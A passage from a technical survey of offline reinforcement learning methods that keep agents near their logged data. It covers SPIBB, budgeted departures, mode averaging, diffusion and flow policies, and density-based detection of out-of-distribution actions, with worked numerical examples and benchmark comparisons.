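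SPIBB counts how often each state-action pair occurs in the log. If the count is below a threshold N, the agent takes that action with the same probability as the behavior policy. The remaining probability goes to the action with the highest estimated value among those with enough data. Suppose a state occurs 50 times, with 30 left turns, 15 straight and 5 right, and the behavior policy's probabilities are 60%, 30% and 10%. With N = 10, the right turn keeps its 10%, however high its estimated value, and the better of the other two gets 90%. The targets use the same probabilities, so the estimate for the right turn has a fixed weight of 10% and is excluded from the maximization. Overestimating the right turn's value therefore cannot make the agent choose it more often.

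A variant lets the agent reduce the probability of a rare action but not increase it. *Safe Policy Improvement with Soft Baseline Bootstrapping* (2019) describes how this removes all probability from rare actions that look worse than the alternatives. The variant has no safety guarantee, but it was safer and performed better than the original in most of the experiments by Laroche and colleagues.

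The experiments used a grid of 25 squares with random slips, and each was repeated 100,000 times with a new dataset. Ordinary learning from the log improved on the behavior policy on average, but its worst 1% of runs were very bad, sometimes even with large datasets. The behavior policy took some actions so rarely that the log contained only one or two examples, and a lucky outcome could make such an action look excellent. Even in its worst 1% of runs, the SPIBB variant did better than the behavior policy. A competing method, which reduced the rewards of rarely tried actions, did about as well on average but failed badly in some runs with small datasets, and it worked only within a narrow range of penalty sizes. In another set of randomly generated tasks, SPIBB's caution made it improve more slowly than ordinary learning on small datasets when the behavior policy was poor.

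The guarantee for the original SPIBB is much weaker than these results. On the grid, where the return is at most 1 and γ = 0.95, the formula requires about 8 million examples of each state-action pair to guarantee, with 95% confidence, a loss of at most 0.1. The experiments used thresholds of around 10 or 20 examples.

For continuous states, SPIBB replaces exact counts with a measure of similarity. Laroche and colleagues tested this on a simulated helicopter with nine actions. To estimate the count for an action in a given state, they weighted each logged use of that action by 1 minus the distance between the two states, or by 0 if the distance exceeded 1. Standard deep Q-learning did worse than the behavior policy on average. SPIBB improved the average with count thresholds of 1 or more, and the worst 10% of runs with thresholds of 8 or more.

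### Limiting the number of departures

The methods so far apply their rule in every state. Liu, Chaudhari and Fakoor (2023), in *Budgeting Counterfactual for Offline RL*, instead limit how many times per episode the agent may depart from the behavior policy. Their method, BCOL, gives the agent a budget of B departures and adds the remaining budget b to the inputs of the critic. While b is above 0, the value of the next state in the Bellman target is the larger of two quantities:

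- the highest Q(s', b − 1, a') over all actions, which is the value of departing now and having one departure fewer later;
- the average of Q(s', b, a') over the behavior policy's actions, which is the value of following that policy and saving the budget.

Another way to restrict the policy is to limit how many times the agent may depart from the behavior policy. Let b be the number of departures left. In both training and deployment, the agent compares the estimated value of departing, which reduces b by one, with that of following the behavior policy. Once b reaches 0, it can only follow the behavior policy. The agent therefore departs where doing so seems most valuable and never exceeds its budget, whereas penalties applied during training don't guarantee a limit on departures. When the behavior policy is unknown, the agent follows a learned imitation of it.

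The budget also limits how often overestimates can enter a chain of targets. In the earlier example with ten unlogged actions, ten maximizations add a bias of about 15, while an unlimited number adds about 152. BCOL's bias could exceed 15, however, because the agent uses its budget where the estimated gain is largest, which may be where the critic is most wrong. Liu and colleagues also note that a departure is not always an OOD action. Always turning right at the junction would use up budget even though the log contains right turns.

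On locomotion tasks of 1,000 steps, a version of BCOL based on soft actor-critic performed about as well with a single departure as some established methods that regularize every step. With ten departures, it scored a total of 746 over nine datasets, more than any model-free method in the comparison but less than two methods that learn a model of the environment (753 and 789). On AntMaze, it scored 396 with a budget of 50, and the next best method scored 378. Making the same number of departures at random times gave worse results, even with a policy trained under the budget, so the timing matters as well as the limit. Liu and colleagues conclude from the single-departure result that D4RL's locomotion tasks, including those with mixed data, strongly favor imitation. High scores on these tasks are therefore limited evidence that a method can improve much on its data.

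## Data with several modes and the actions between them

A policy constraint can produce an OOD action even when the critic's estimates are correct. This happens when the logged actions for a state form separate clusters, called modes, and the constraint pulls the actor towards a point between them. Logs that combine actions from several people or programs often have this structure.

*Imitation Learning as f-Divergence Minimization* (2019) gives the example of experts who sometimes steer left around an obstacle and sometimes right. Suppose that steering ranges from −1 to 1, and that half the logged actions at the obstacle are −0.8 and half are +0.8. If an actor with a single output x imitates them by minimizing squared error, its average error is

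½(x + 0.8)² + ½(x − 0.8)² = x² + 0.64

The minimum is at x = 0, so the actor drives straight into the obstacle, which no logged driver did. This is mode averaging, which means fitting one central action to data that contain several distinct good actions.

A Gaussian policy has the same problem because it has only one peak. The best-fitting Gaussian has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.8. Its density is about 0.50 at 0 and 0.30 at either action in the data, so a detector based on this density would rank steering straight into the obstacle as the most normal action. If any steering between −0.4 and 0.4 hits the obstacle, an agent that samples from this Gaussian crashes about 38% of the time, and one that always takes the mean crashes every time.

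Weighted imitation only shifts the mean. If AWAC gives right turns three times the weight of left turns, the mean moves to 0.4, which is still not an action in the dataset.

### Covering every mode or choosing one

The KL divergence has two directions, and they lead a policy with a single peak to treat the two modes differently:

- **Forward KL** averages log(β(a|s)/π(a|s)) over the logged actions. It is large if the policy rarely takes an action that is common in the log, so minimizing it spreads the policy over every mode.
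- **Reverse KL**, the version used in the KL limits described earlier, averages log(π(a|s)/β(a|s)) over the policy's own actions. It is large if the policy often takes actions that are rare in the log, so minimizing it tends to concentrate the policy on one mode.

*A Divergence Minimization Perspective on Imitation Learning Methods* (2019) explains that ordinary imitation minimizes the forward KL by maximizing the probability of the logged actions.

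For a numerical comparison, suppose the logged steering actions scatter around −0.8 and +0.8 with a standard deviation of 0.1:

| Gaussian policy | Forward KL | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|
| mean 0, standard deviation 0.81 | 1.4 | 11.1 |
| mean 0.8, standard deviation 0.1 | 63.3 | 0.7 |

Forward KL favors the wide policy that often hits the obstacle, while reverse KL favors the policy that always passes on the right.

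However, *Greedification Operators for Policy Optimization* (2021) points out that gradient descent on the reverse KL may settle on a suboptimal mode. An actor that starts slightly to the right of center may end up at +0.8 even if −0.8 is better. Reverse KL also requires an estimate of β that is low between the modes. If that estimate is a fitted Gaussian, the best match is again a policy centered on the collision. *Don't Trade Off Safety* (2025) therefore uses a diffusion model of the logged actions as its estimate, but notes that reverse KL is harder to optimize than forward KL.

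The two directions conflict because the policy's shape is limited. *Iteratively Refined Behavior Regularization for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2023) shows that both have the same solution when the policy is a table with a separate probability for every action. This is a reason to use policies that can represent several modes.

### When the critic breaks the tie

TD3+BC adds a squared-error imitation penalty to TD3, a standard actor-critic algorithm. Its actor is deterministic, meaning that it outputs one action per state. At the obstacle, the actor maximizes

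Q(s,x) − λ(x² + 0.64)

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. Apart from a constant, this is the penalty it would face if every logged driver had steered at 0, so the penalty contains no information about where the two modes are.

At x = 0 the penalty has no slope, so any slope in the critic moves the actor. If the critic's estimate rises to the right at a constant rate g, the actor settles at g/(2λ). With g = 0.4λ, it reaches only 0.2 and still hits the obstacle. It reaches the logged action only when g = 1.6λ, and at g = 2λ it overshoots to full right lock.

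If the critic assigns equal values to the two sides, it must assign a low enough value to the collision to move the actor away from it. For a critic of the form Q(s,0) + kx², the actor leaves 0 only if k is greater than λ. But the log contains no collisions at this obstacle, so the critic can learn this dip in value only by generalizing from other states. If it interpolates smoothly between two equally good actions, there may be no dip, and if it overestimates the value of the middle, it keeps the actor there.

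*TD3 with Reverse KL Regularizer for Offline Reinforcement Learning from Mixed Datasets* (Cai, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) replaces this penalty with one based on reverse KL. The new penalty includes a term that pushes the actor away from the midpoint between pairs of logged actions, and it is stronger in states where the logged actions vary little. The method did better than earlier ones on most D4RL tasks tested and performed best on datasets that mixed several behavior policies.

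### Mixture and autoregressive policies

The most direct remedy is a policy whose action distribution can have more than one peak. A mixture policy combines several Gaussians, so at the obstacle it can center one at −0.8 and another at +0.8. An autoregressive policy chooses the action's dimensions one at a time, conditioning each on those already chosen. If left turns in the log go with braking and right turns with acceleration, the policy can keep those pairs together.

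Cetin, Tirinzoni and colleagues (2024) found in *Simple Ingredients for Offline Reinforcement Learning* that such policies do not always help. They collected data from agents trained on different tasks, such as standing, walking and running, and merged it into one log with rewards for a single task. On a simulated humanoid, AWAC's average score fell from 71 on data from the target task to 18 on the merged log, and TD3+BC's fell from 47 to 12. The merged log included all the data from the target task, so the added data caused the drop.

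The researchers trained an autoregressive model of the logged actions, with ten peaks per action dimension, and found that the mean of AWAC's Gaussian could be far from the actions the method was trying to match. This was consistent with mode averaging, which seemed a natural explanation. But performance collapsed, even on data from a single task, when they gave the policy five Gaussians or a normalizing flow, another model that can represent complex distributions. It also collapsed when they used reverse KL with the autoregressive model as the estimate of β. Forcing that model's peaks to be wide made it less accurate but improved the results.

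Cetin and colleagues suggest that the more flexible policies settled too early on copying a mediocre part of the log and made too little use of the critic's estimates. A single wide Gaussian may prevent this, even though it averages the modes. Larger networks did help. With these and five critics instead of two, but still with Gaussian policies, AWAC scored 88 on the merged humanoid data and TD3+BC scored 86. Most of the drop therefore seems to have come from networks too small for the wider range of states and actions. These results conflict with those of Cai and colleagues, so the benefit of reverse KL may depend on the data and on how a method implements it.

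### PLAS: choosing within a latent space

BCQ samples actions from a variational autoencoder, so it seldom considers actions that are rare in the log. *PLAS* (Zhou, Bajracharya and Held, 2020) instead trains the actor to output the autoencoder's latent vector z, which the decoder turns into an action. The actor can choose any z with coordinates between −2 and 2, which is two standard deviations either side of the mean. In principle, it can therefore choose a supported action every time, even if that action is rare.

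PLAS gained the most on mixed data. It scored a total of 297 on the three medium-expert locomotion datasets, compared with 185 for BCQ. On the medium datasets, each collected by one policy, PLAS scored 117 and BCQ 148. This fits the argument for PLAS, but BCQ's medium-expert total is far below the 280 that Gao and colleagues report, so part of the gap may come from differences in the data or code. Zhou and colleagues also tested PLAS on a real robot that slides its gripper along the edge of a cloth. The dataset combined about 7,000 steps from an earlier training run with five expert episodes. PLAS performed about as well as the expert, while BCQ did about as badly as imitation.

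PLAS can still produce actions between modes, because its neural decoder is continuous. If one z decodes to −0.8 and another to +0.8, some z between them decodes to 0. Random draws of z may seldom produce that action, but PLAS trains its actor to output the z with the highest critic value, so the actor can still cause the collision if the critic overestimates the value of 0.

### Diffusion policies

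A diffusion policy turns random noise into an action in several small denoising steps. Training adds noise to logged actions and fits a network to predict that noise from the noisy action, the noise level and the state. The loss is again a squared error, but it does not lead to mode averaging.

The best prediction of the original action depends on the noise level. Suppose a noisy steering action is 0.3. If the noise has a standard deviation of 2, the original could have been either −0.8 or +0.8, and the best guess under squared error is about 0.05. If the standard deviation is 0.3, the original was almost certainly +0.8, and the best guess is about 0.79. The early denoising steps therefore stay near the middle, and the later ones move towards one of the modes.

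Wang, Hunt and Zhou (2022), in *Diffusion Policies as an Expressive Policy Class for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, combine this loss with a term that raises the critic's estimate of the final action. They illustrate the method, Diffusion-QL, on a one-step task with two-dimensional actions. The log contains 10,000 actions in four tight clusters, above, below, left and right of the center. When the goal was only to imitate the log, the methods gave different results:

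- A Gaussian put its highest density in the empty center.
- A variational autoencoder covered the four clusters but also put high density between them, and some runs missed a cluster.
- A diffusion model with 50 steps reproduced all four clusters.

The researchers then gave the bottom cluster the highest average reward. Diffusion-QL converged on it, but TD3+BC did not. BCQ put most of its actions in the diagonal gaps between clusters, and BEAR scattered its actions. With two denoising steps, Diffusion-QL produced a few actions in regions without data, but with 50 steps, its actions stayed within the clusters. The test is easier than most offline tasks in one respect, because all 10,000 actions belong to the same state.

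On D4RL, Diffusion-QL used five diffusion steps to limit computation. It averaged 88 on nine locomotion datasets, compared with 75 for TD3+BC. Some of the largest gains came on data from a single policy, where handling conflicts between contributing policies can't explain the improvement. On Hopper's medium dataset, for example, Diffusion-QL scored 91 and TD3+BC scored 59.

In an ablation on the three medium-expert datasets, replacing the autoencoder in BCQ with a diffusion model raised the average score only from 105 to 106. When the critic trained the generator directly, as in Diffusion-QL, the diffusion model averaged 107 and the autoencoder 77. The more accurate generator thus mattered mainly when the method did not separately limit how far it could adjust the generated actions.

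A diffusion model's reconstruction error can also serve as a novelty score: *Beyond Penalization* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) detects OOD actions by how poorly the model reconstructs them.

### Flow policies

Diffusion-QL has to pass the critic's gradient back through every denoising step, which is slow and can make training unstable. Park, Li and Levine (2025), in *Flow Q-Learning*, avoid this by using two policies. The first is a flow policy, which learns a velocity field that moves random noise z to a logged action in ten steps. It only imitates the log. The second policy maps the same z to an action in one step. It maximizes

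Q(s, one-step action) − α(one-step action − flow action)²

The squared error here compares the two policies for the same z, so it does not average the modes. If the flow sends one z to −0.8 and another to +0.8, the one-step policy has a separate target for each. But the penalty grows with distance from the target, regardless of whether the data contain the actions in between. If the critic's estimate rises to the right with slope α, the action that started at −0.8 settles at −0.3, which hits the obstacle. The balance between the critic and the penalty therefore still matters, and Park and colleagues had to tune α for each task.

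*Flow Q-Learning* tests its method mainly on OGBench, a newer and generally harder benchmark than D4RL, and compares it with ReBRAC, a similar method with a Gaussian policy. The method did better than ReBRAC on robot-arm tasks, whose data have many modes. Its success rate was 29% to ReBRAC's 12% on tasks with two cubes, and 56% to 41% on tasks with drawers and other objects. ReBRAC did better in the largest ant maze, by 26% to 9%, and on D4RL's robot-hand tasks, with an average score of 59 to 52.

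The policy's flexibility explains only part of the gains. When the researchers trained a flow policy directly on the critic's gradient, as Diffusion-QL does, it reached only 15% on the two-cube tasks. On the one-cube tasks it scored 79%, compared with 91% for ReBRAC. In *One-Step Flow Q-Learning*, Nguyen and Yoo (2025) train a one-step flow policy without a second model to imitate. It outperformed Diffusion-QL on D4RL with less computation.

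### Merged datasets with conflicting actions

A policy that can represent both modes still has to choose between them, and in a merged log one contributor's actions may be much worse than another's. *Mitigating Constraint Conflict in Offline RL* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by giving more weight to logged actions close to the actor's current choice. The method then pulls the actor towards the weighted geometric median, the point with the smallest weighted sum of distances to the logged actions.

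If the actor steers at 0.2, its squared distances to the logged actions +0.8 and −0.8 are 0.36 and 1. The weights are the inverses of these distances, so +0.8 gets about 74% of the total. The weighted mean is about 0.38, which hits the obstacle. The weighted median is +0.8, because that action has more than half the weight. If the actor steers at exactly 0, the weights are equal and every point between the two actions is a median, so the critic still has to break the tie.

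The weights depend on how close a logged action is to the actor's choice, not on how good it is, so an actor that starts nearer to a bad action is pulled towards it until the critic outweighs the constraint. The weights are also normalized over the actions logged in the same state. With continuous states there is usually only one such action, so it gets a weight of 1 however far it is from the actor's choice.

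Chen and colleagues report the best score on five of nine D4RL locomotion datasets. Their total was 813, compared with 678 for TD3+BC and 811 for PRDC, another method based on distances between actions. But TD3+BC reached 816 on the same datasets when Cetin and colleagues gave it larger networks, five critics and the best settings for each dataset. The totals are not strictly comparable because the tuning differs, but they suggest that results on these benchmarks can't be used to separate the benefit of resolving conflicts from that of larger networks and more tuning.

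## Scoring actions by estimated behavior density

An explicit density detector measures how plausible an action is, whereas BCQ's generator only proposes plausible actions. The detector fits a model β̂(a|s) to the logged actions and uses −log β̂(a|s), evaluated at the action the actor proposes, as a novelty score. In the earlier steering example, with a standard deviation of 0.1 around each mode, an accurate model gives a log-density of about 0.7 at +0.8 and about −31 at 0, where the car hits the obstacle.

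A method can compare this log-density with a threshold to accept or reject the action. It can also include it in the actor's loss, so that training balances an action's novelty against its estimated value.

### From a support constraint to SPOT's loss

Gao and colleagues criticized SPOT (supported policy optimization) for favoring common actions. *Supported Policy Optimization for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2022) derives the method from the definition of support, starting with a Bellman target that maximizes only over actions with β(a'|s') > ε. If excluding the other actions lowers the target computed from the exact Q-function by at most α, the optimal values under this constraint are within α/(1 − γ) of the unrestricted ones. With γ = 0.99 and α = 0.1, the constraint lowers the optimal values by at most 10.

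The actor is deterministic and takes the action π(s) in state s. Wu and colleagues want it to maximize the average of Q(s,π(s)) over the logged states, subject to

log β(π(s)|s) > log ε in every state s

With continuous states, this is an infinite number of constraints. They therefore require only that the average of log β(π(s)|s) over the logged states exceeds log ε. Replacing that constraint with a penalty of weight λ gives the loss that the actor minimizes on average:

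−Q(s,π(s)) − λ log β(π(s)|s)

Because the constraint applies to the average log-density over states, it guarantees nothing about individual states. If log ε is −5, an actor whose actions have a log-density of 0 in 90% of states and −40 in the other 10% satisfies the constraint, because the average is −4. In that 10% of states, its actions have a density of about 4 × 10⁻¹⁸.

The penalty also removes the threshold. Wu and colleagues set λ by hand, so ε no longer appears in the loss, and the actor can take any action with a high enough Q-value. By default, they divide Q by its average absolute value in the training batch. With λ = 0.1, an action with one-thousandth the density of another receives an extra penalty of 0.1 × log 1000, or about 0.69. The loss favors that action only if its Q-value is higher by more than 69% of that average. With λ = 0.5, the difference has to exceed 345%.

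### The evidence lower bound

SPOT estimates β with a conditional variational autoencoder, the type of model that BCQ uses to generate actions. The model's density at an action is the average of the decoder's density p(a|z,s) over all latent vectors z from the standard normal distribution p(z). This integral is intractable, so SPOT uses the evidence lower bound (ELBO):

log p(a|s) ≥ E[log p(a|z,s)] − KL(q(z|a,s) ‖ p(z))

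Here q(z|a,s) is the encoder's Gaussian, and E is the average over z drawn from it. The first term is high if the decoder reproduces the action well from those values of z. The second term subtracts a penalty if those values are unusual under the standard normal. An action therefore scores poorly if the decoder can't reproduce it, or can reproduce it only from rare values of z.

The gap between the ELBO and the log-density is the KL divergence from the encoder's Gaussian to the true distribution of z given the action. Suppose the decoder turns every positive z into a steering action near +0.8 and every negative z into one near −0.8. Given an action of +0.8, z then follows the positive half of a normal distribution, which no Gaussian can match. The log-density at +0.8 is 0.69, but the best possible ELBO is about 0.09, which understates the density by almost half. A threshold could allow for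 a constant gap, but the gap generally varies between actions, so the ELBO may rank two actions in the wrong order.

Averaging importance weights over L draws of z tightens the bound. Wu and colleagues found that a larger L did not improve the agent's returns, so they use L = 1, which gives the ELBO. They also train the autoencoder with a weight of 0.5 on the KL term. With a weight below 1, the training objective is no longer guaranteed to be a lower bound on the log-density.

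### SPOT's training and scores

SPOT trains the autoencoder on the log for 100,000 steps and freezes it before training TD3 for a million steps. It adds the density penalty to the actor's loss and leaves the critic's loss unchanged. Because SPOT doesn't use the autoencoder at deployment, it runs more than twice as fast as BCQ. Training took about 3.4 hours, compared with 2 hours for TD3+BC on the same hardware.

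SPOT scored a total of 773 on the nine locomotion datasets. The next best method in the comparison was CQL, which lowers the critic's estimates for unlogged actions and scored 699. SPOT's whole advantage came from the medium and medium-replay data. On medium-expert data, SPOT scored 298, CQL 306 and TD3+BC 299. An expert would total 300, so there was little room for the methods to differ. On AntMaze, SPOT scored 360, behind the in-sample method IQL (392) but ahead of CQL (218).

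Wu and colleagues chose λ separately for each dataset from up to six values by running the trained agents in the simulator. They then retrained with ten new random seeds for the final scores, which avoids reporting a lucky run. However, choosing λ this way requires access to the real task, which an offline agent may not have.

### What other density models compute and cost

| Model | What it returns | Work for each score |
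|---|---|---|
| Kernel density | average of Gaussian bumps centered on logged points | a search for nearby points in the dataset |
| Variational autoencoder | a lower bound on the log-density | one encoder pass, and one decoder pass per draw of z |
| Normalizing flow | the model's exact log-density | one pass through a series of invertible layers |
| Diffusion model | a lower bound summed over noise levels | one network pass per noise level |
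| Continuous flow | the model's log-density, apart from integration error | several integration steps, each requiring derivatives |

A normalizing flow turns noise z into an action through an invertible function, so each action comes from exactly one z. The action's log-density is log p(z) minus the log of the factor by which the function stretches volume at that point. For example, if z is standard normal, the function a = 0.8 + 0.1z compresses distances tenfold and so raises the density tenfold. At a = 0.8, where z = 0, the log-density is −0.92 + 2.30 = 1.38. In several dimensions, the stretching factor is a determinant, which the flow's layers are designed to make fast to compute. The resulting density is exact for the fitted model, but that model may still be a poor estimate of β.

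A continuous flow moves noise to an action along a velocity field, as in *Flow Q-Learning*. To score an action, the program follows the field back to the noise and subtracts the total divergence along the path, which measures how much the field spreads neighboring points apart, from the noise's log density. *Flow Actor-Critic for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Chae, Park and colleagues, 2026) compares this score with others on two-dimensional data with four modes. A continuous flow with ten integration steps generated good samples and separated the modes from the gaps between them. A diffusion model with 50 steps also generated good samples, but its lower bound on log density barely separated the modes from the gaps, so a model that generates realistic actions may still be a poor detector.

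Chae and colleagues use the flow's density to penalize the critic. The penalty on an actor's action has weight max(0, 1 − β̂(a|s)/ε), which is zero when the density is above the threshold ε and rises linearly as the density falls from ε to zero. Their method scored about 794 on the nine locomotion datasets and 543 on AntMaze. Flow Q-learning, which has the same kind of actor but no density penalty, scored 647 and 501. This comparison is better evidence for the value of a density score than a comparison with SPOT, because SPOT also has a different kind of actor.

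*ReBRAC-v2* (2026) uses a normalizing flow as its policy, and its penalty depends on the exact likelihood of the logged actions under that policy. SPOT instead penalizes the policy's actions according to how likely they are under β.

*Generative OOD-regularized Model-based Policy Optimization* (Tumay, Huang et al., 2026) tests all five types of model in one method, GORMPO. The method limits the kernel estimate to the 100 nearest points and the diffusion bound to 20–50 of about 1,000 noise levels. On HalfCheetah's medium-expert data, complete training runs averaged between 380 minutes with diffusion and 614 with a normalizing flow, so the choice of density model was not the main factor in training time.

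The scores differed much more in scale. On a thinned-out Hopper dataset, the average negative log-likelihood of test data was 0.4 for the kernel estimate, 5.8 for the autoencoder, 258 for the normalizing flow and about 355,000 for diffusion, so a threshold chosen for one model can't be used for another.

### CPED: combining likelihood with adversarial training

*Constrained Policy Optimization with Explicit Behavior Density for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) replaces SPOT's lower bound with the density of a normalizing flow. Its method, CPED, trains the flow to maximize the likelihood of the logged data. It also trains the flow adversarially, to fool a discriminator network that learns to distinguish generated data from logged data. Zhang and colleagues argue that likelihood training alone tends to cover every mode, however rare, while adversarial training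 alone can miss modes and give poor likelihoods.

CPED trains its density model for 20,000 steps before the actor and critic start, then continues training it alongside them until it is stable. It defines the safe region as the points where −log β̂ is below a threshold and penalizes the actor for leaving this region. The penalty weight starts high and drops after 200,000 to 300,000 steps.

CPED scored 792 on the locomotion datasets and 377 on AntMaze, 19 and 17 points more than SPOT. The locomotion difference is smaller than the reported spread of 38 on CPED's total. CPED's changing penalty weight did much better than a constant one on most locomotion tasks, so the gain over SPOT may not come from the density model. However, the same schedule did not help SPOT on three tasks.

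An appendix to *Constrained Policy Optimization with Explicit Behavior Density for Offline Reinforcement Learning* tests its flow-based density model on about 12.8 million points from a two-dimensional Gaussian. Real samples had an average log-likelihood of −2.9, compared with −24 for the flow's samples and −141 for an autoencoder's. If these are likelihoods under the true Gaussian, as the value for real samples suggests, the flow's samples were typically almost seven standard deviations from the center, compared with 1.4 for real ones, which is a large error on one of the simplest distributions. The test measures the quality of generated samples, while a detector needs accurate densities at the actions the actor proposes.

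### GORMPO: a bounded penalty on simulated rewards

GORMPO learns a model of the environment and trains the agent partly on simulated steps. For each one, the environment model predicts a reward r̂ and a next state ŝ'. A density model, trained beforehand on the log, then scores the next state together with the action. With a threshold τ on the log-density, the agent receives the reward

r̂ − λ tanh(max(τ − log p(ŝ',a), 0))

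If the log-density is above τ, there is no penalty. The penalty is 0.46λ when the log-density is 0.5 below τ and 0.995λ when it is 3 below, and it never exceeds λ. This limit keeps training stable even though the density models have very different scales. But the penalty barely distinguishes a pair whose density is 20 times below the threshold from one that is practically impossible.

The score is a joint density, so it measures how rare the next state is as well as how unusual the action is. Suppose one logged step in 10,000 leads to a certain state, and 90% of those steps use the same action. The probability of that pair is 0.00009. If another state follows one step in ten, and 0.1% of those steps use some odd action, the probability of that pair is 0.0001. GORMPO therefore scores the odd action as slightly more normal than the common one. This suits its purpose of keeping simulated steps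 close to the logged data, but it makes the score a poor detector of OOD actions in the narrow sense. As Tumay and colleagues acknowledge, the score also ignores the state in which the agent took the action.

The GORMPO paper proves that the method's guaranteed return falls by at most λe/(1 − γ) if the estimated log-density is wrong by at most e. This error bound must hold for every possible state-action pair, including those far from the data, and the paper notes that nobody can verify that it does.

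### Thresholds from held-out data

Tumay and colleagues set τ at the 1st percentile of the scores on validation data, which are logged steps that the density model did not train on. Held-out data are necessary because a model usually gives higher densities to its own training examples. With this threshold, the detector rejects about 1% of logged steps. This false-alarm rate also holds for new data from the same source, even if the density model is inaccurate.

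The miss rate is the share of OOD actions that the detector accepts. It depends on how those actions score, so it can't be measured from the log, which contains none. In the steering example, a 1% threshold on an accurate two-peaked density accepts actions within about 0.26 of either mode and rejects every collision. A single fitted Gaussian peaks at 0, so the same rule rejects the outermost 1% of logged actions and accepts every collision. Both detectors have a false-alarm rate of 1%, but their miss rates for collisions are 0% and 100%.

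Even a low miss rate may not be enough, because the actor searches for actions with high value estimates. If a detector independently misses each OOD action with 5% probability, it has a 99.4% chance of accepting at least one of 100 OOD actions with overestimated values. Raising the density threshold would reduce misses, but if expert actions make up 0.5% of a log and have the lowest densities, even a threshold that rejects only the lowest-density 1% of logged actions can exclude all of them.

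A single threshold is also stricter in some states than in others. If a behavior policy with six action dimensions has a standard deviation of 0.5 in one state and 0.1 in another, its peak density is 5⁶, or about 16,000, times higher in the second state. A threshold low enough to accept the most typical action in the first state also accepts actions 4.4 standard deviations from the mean in the second.

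One of the two rules that Chae and colleagues use sets each state's threshold to the density of the action logged there. Even if a policy imitated β perfectly, its actions would fall below the threshold half the time. Their other rule uses the lowest density of any logged action, which rejects nothing in the log but lets a single outlier set the threshold for every state. CPED uses the mean likelihood of the training batch. If this means the average log-density, about 42% of the logged actions would fall outside the safe region for a six-dimensional Gaussian policy, so the rule would favor common actions much more than a 1% threshold does.

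Researchers have to supply their own OOD examples to estimate a miss rate. Tumay and colleagues create them by adding noise with a shifted mean to logged states and actions. The estimated miss rate applies to examples of that kind, which may not resemble the actions that an actor finds by exploiting errors in its critic.

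## Where learned density models fail to find the support

A density detector's miss rate depends on how wrong the model is about actions missing from the log, where no data constrain it directly. These errors have several causes, and fixing one may not fix another. For example, a more flexible model can represent the gaps between modes, but it can't supply information that the log lacks.

### Models with the wrong shape

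A misspecified model can't represent the true distribution, however much data it gets. A single Gaussian fitted to two clusters peaks between them, as in the steering example. In the four-mode test by Chae and colleagues, each mode is a Gaussian around one of the points (±0.5, ±0.5), with a variance of 0.008 in each dimension. The true density is about nine trillion times higher at a mode than at the center, but the best-fitting Gaussian has a density 2.6 times higher at the center. A variational autoencoder found all four modes but also generated a noticeable number of actions outside them.

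Wu and colleagues measured how much the model's shape affects returns by replacing the autoencoder in SPOT with a Gaussian model of the behavior policy. The total scores were:

| Datasets | Gaussian | Autoencoder |
|---|---|---|
| medium (3) | 217 | 231 |
| medium-replay (3) | 242 | 244 |
| medium-expert (3) | 263 | 298 |
| AntMaze (6) | 296 | 360 |

The Gaussian trailed the autoencoder most on medium-expert and AntMaze data. This fits the explanation that it puts density in the gaps between modes, since medium-expert data combine two distinct policies, and the logged robots in AntMaze may leave the same spot in different directions. Medium-replay data also combine many policies, but the Gaussian scored almost as well as the autoencoder there, possibly because successive versions of one policy overlap enough for a single peak to describe them. The evidence is not very precise, because more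 than half of the medium-expert shortfall came from Hopper, where the Gaussian's scores varied widely between runs.

### Errors in the computed score

Even a model with a suitable shape may return an inaccurate score. Because the gap between the ELBO and the log-density varies between actions, SPOT's actor can improve its score by moving to an action with a smaller gap instead of a higher density. Suppose two actions have log-densities of 1.0 and 0.5 and gaps of 0.8 and 0.1. Their ELBOs are 0.2 and 0.4, so the action with the lower density receives the smaller penalty. If both gaps were 0.8, the ranking would be correct.

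Wu and colleagues tightened the bound by using 5 or 10 draws from the encoder instead of 1, and found similar returns on the locomotion datasets. Together with the Gaussian results, this suggests that a density model needs roughly the right shape and that small improvements in its accuracy matter little. But it doesn't show that the gap is harmless, because the comparison left out AntMaze, where the choice of model mattered most, and ten draws may not tighten the bound much. The researchers used 500 draws when they wanted accurate densities for analyzing trained agents.

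A continuous flow has no such gap, but its density is only as accurate as the numerical integration. Chae and colleagues varied the number of integration steps in the four-mode test. With three steps, the flow's density failed to separate the modes from the empty regions, while ten steps were enough. Their agent also needed at least ten steps to perform well.

### What maximum likelihood leaves unchecked

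Most density models learn by maximizing the average log-density of the logged actions. This objective penalizes high density elsewhere only indirectly. A model's total probability is 1, so any probability it assigns to regions without data leaves less for the logged actions.

This indirect penalty can be tiny. Suppose the logged values of a one-dimensional action follow a Gaussian with a standard deviation of 0.1. A model matches this Gaussian but moves 5% of its probability to a narrow spike far from the data, with a standard deviation of 0.005. The average log-density of the logged actions falls by only 0.05, but the density at the top of the spike is 3.99, compared with 3.79 at the most typical logged action. A detector would therefore rate an action that nobody took as more normal than any logged action.

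Neural networks vary fairly smoothly, so they may seldom produce such a spike, but the example shows that a good likelihood on held-out data does not rule one out. Image models have a similar problem, since they can assign higher likelihoods to unfamiliar kinds of images than to the kind they were trained on.

### Rare good actions in diffuse data

A perfect density model can still lead a method to reject good actions. Actions from a contributor whose behavior varies widely are spread thinly, so they have low densities even if they make up a substantial part of the log.

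Suppose 95% of the logged actions in a state come from a steady but mediocre policy and 5% from a better policy that explores more. The policies' actions have standard deviations of 0.1 and 0.5 in each of six action dimensions, and their centers are far apart. The density at the center of the better policy's actions is then about 300,000 times lower than at the center of the mediocre policy's. With λ = 0.1, SPOT's loss favors the better policy's central action only if its Q-value exceeds that of the mediocre policy's by more than 1.26 times the average absolute Q-value in the batch. A hard threshold that rejects the 1% of logged actions with the lowest densities is less severe, excluding about a fifth of the better policy's actions, but one that rejects 5% excludes nearly all of them.

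*ReFORM* (2026) makes the same objection to KL penalties. The resulting dilemma for methods that regularize only the actor, as Chae and colleagues describe it, is that a strong constraint makes the agent copy the common, worse actions, while a weak one lets it pursue overestimated values outside the data. Chae and colleagues combine a weak constraint on the actor with a density penalty on the critic. *ReFORM* trains a flow to imitate the logged actions, then learns which starting noise to feed it, within the limits of the original noise. Because *ReFORM* does not score actions by density, a rare action is as available as a common one, provided the flow has learned to generate it.

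### Borrowing actions from neighboring states

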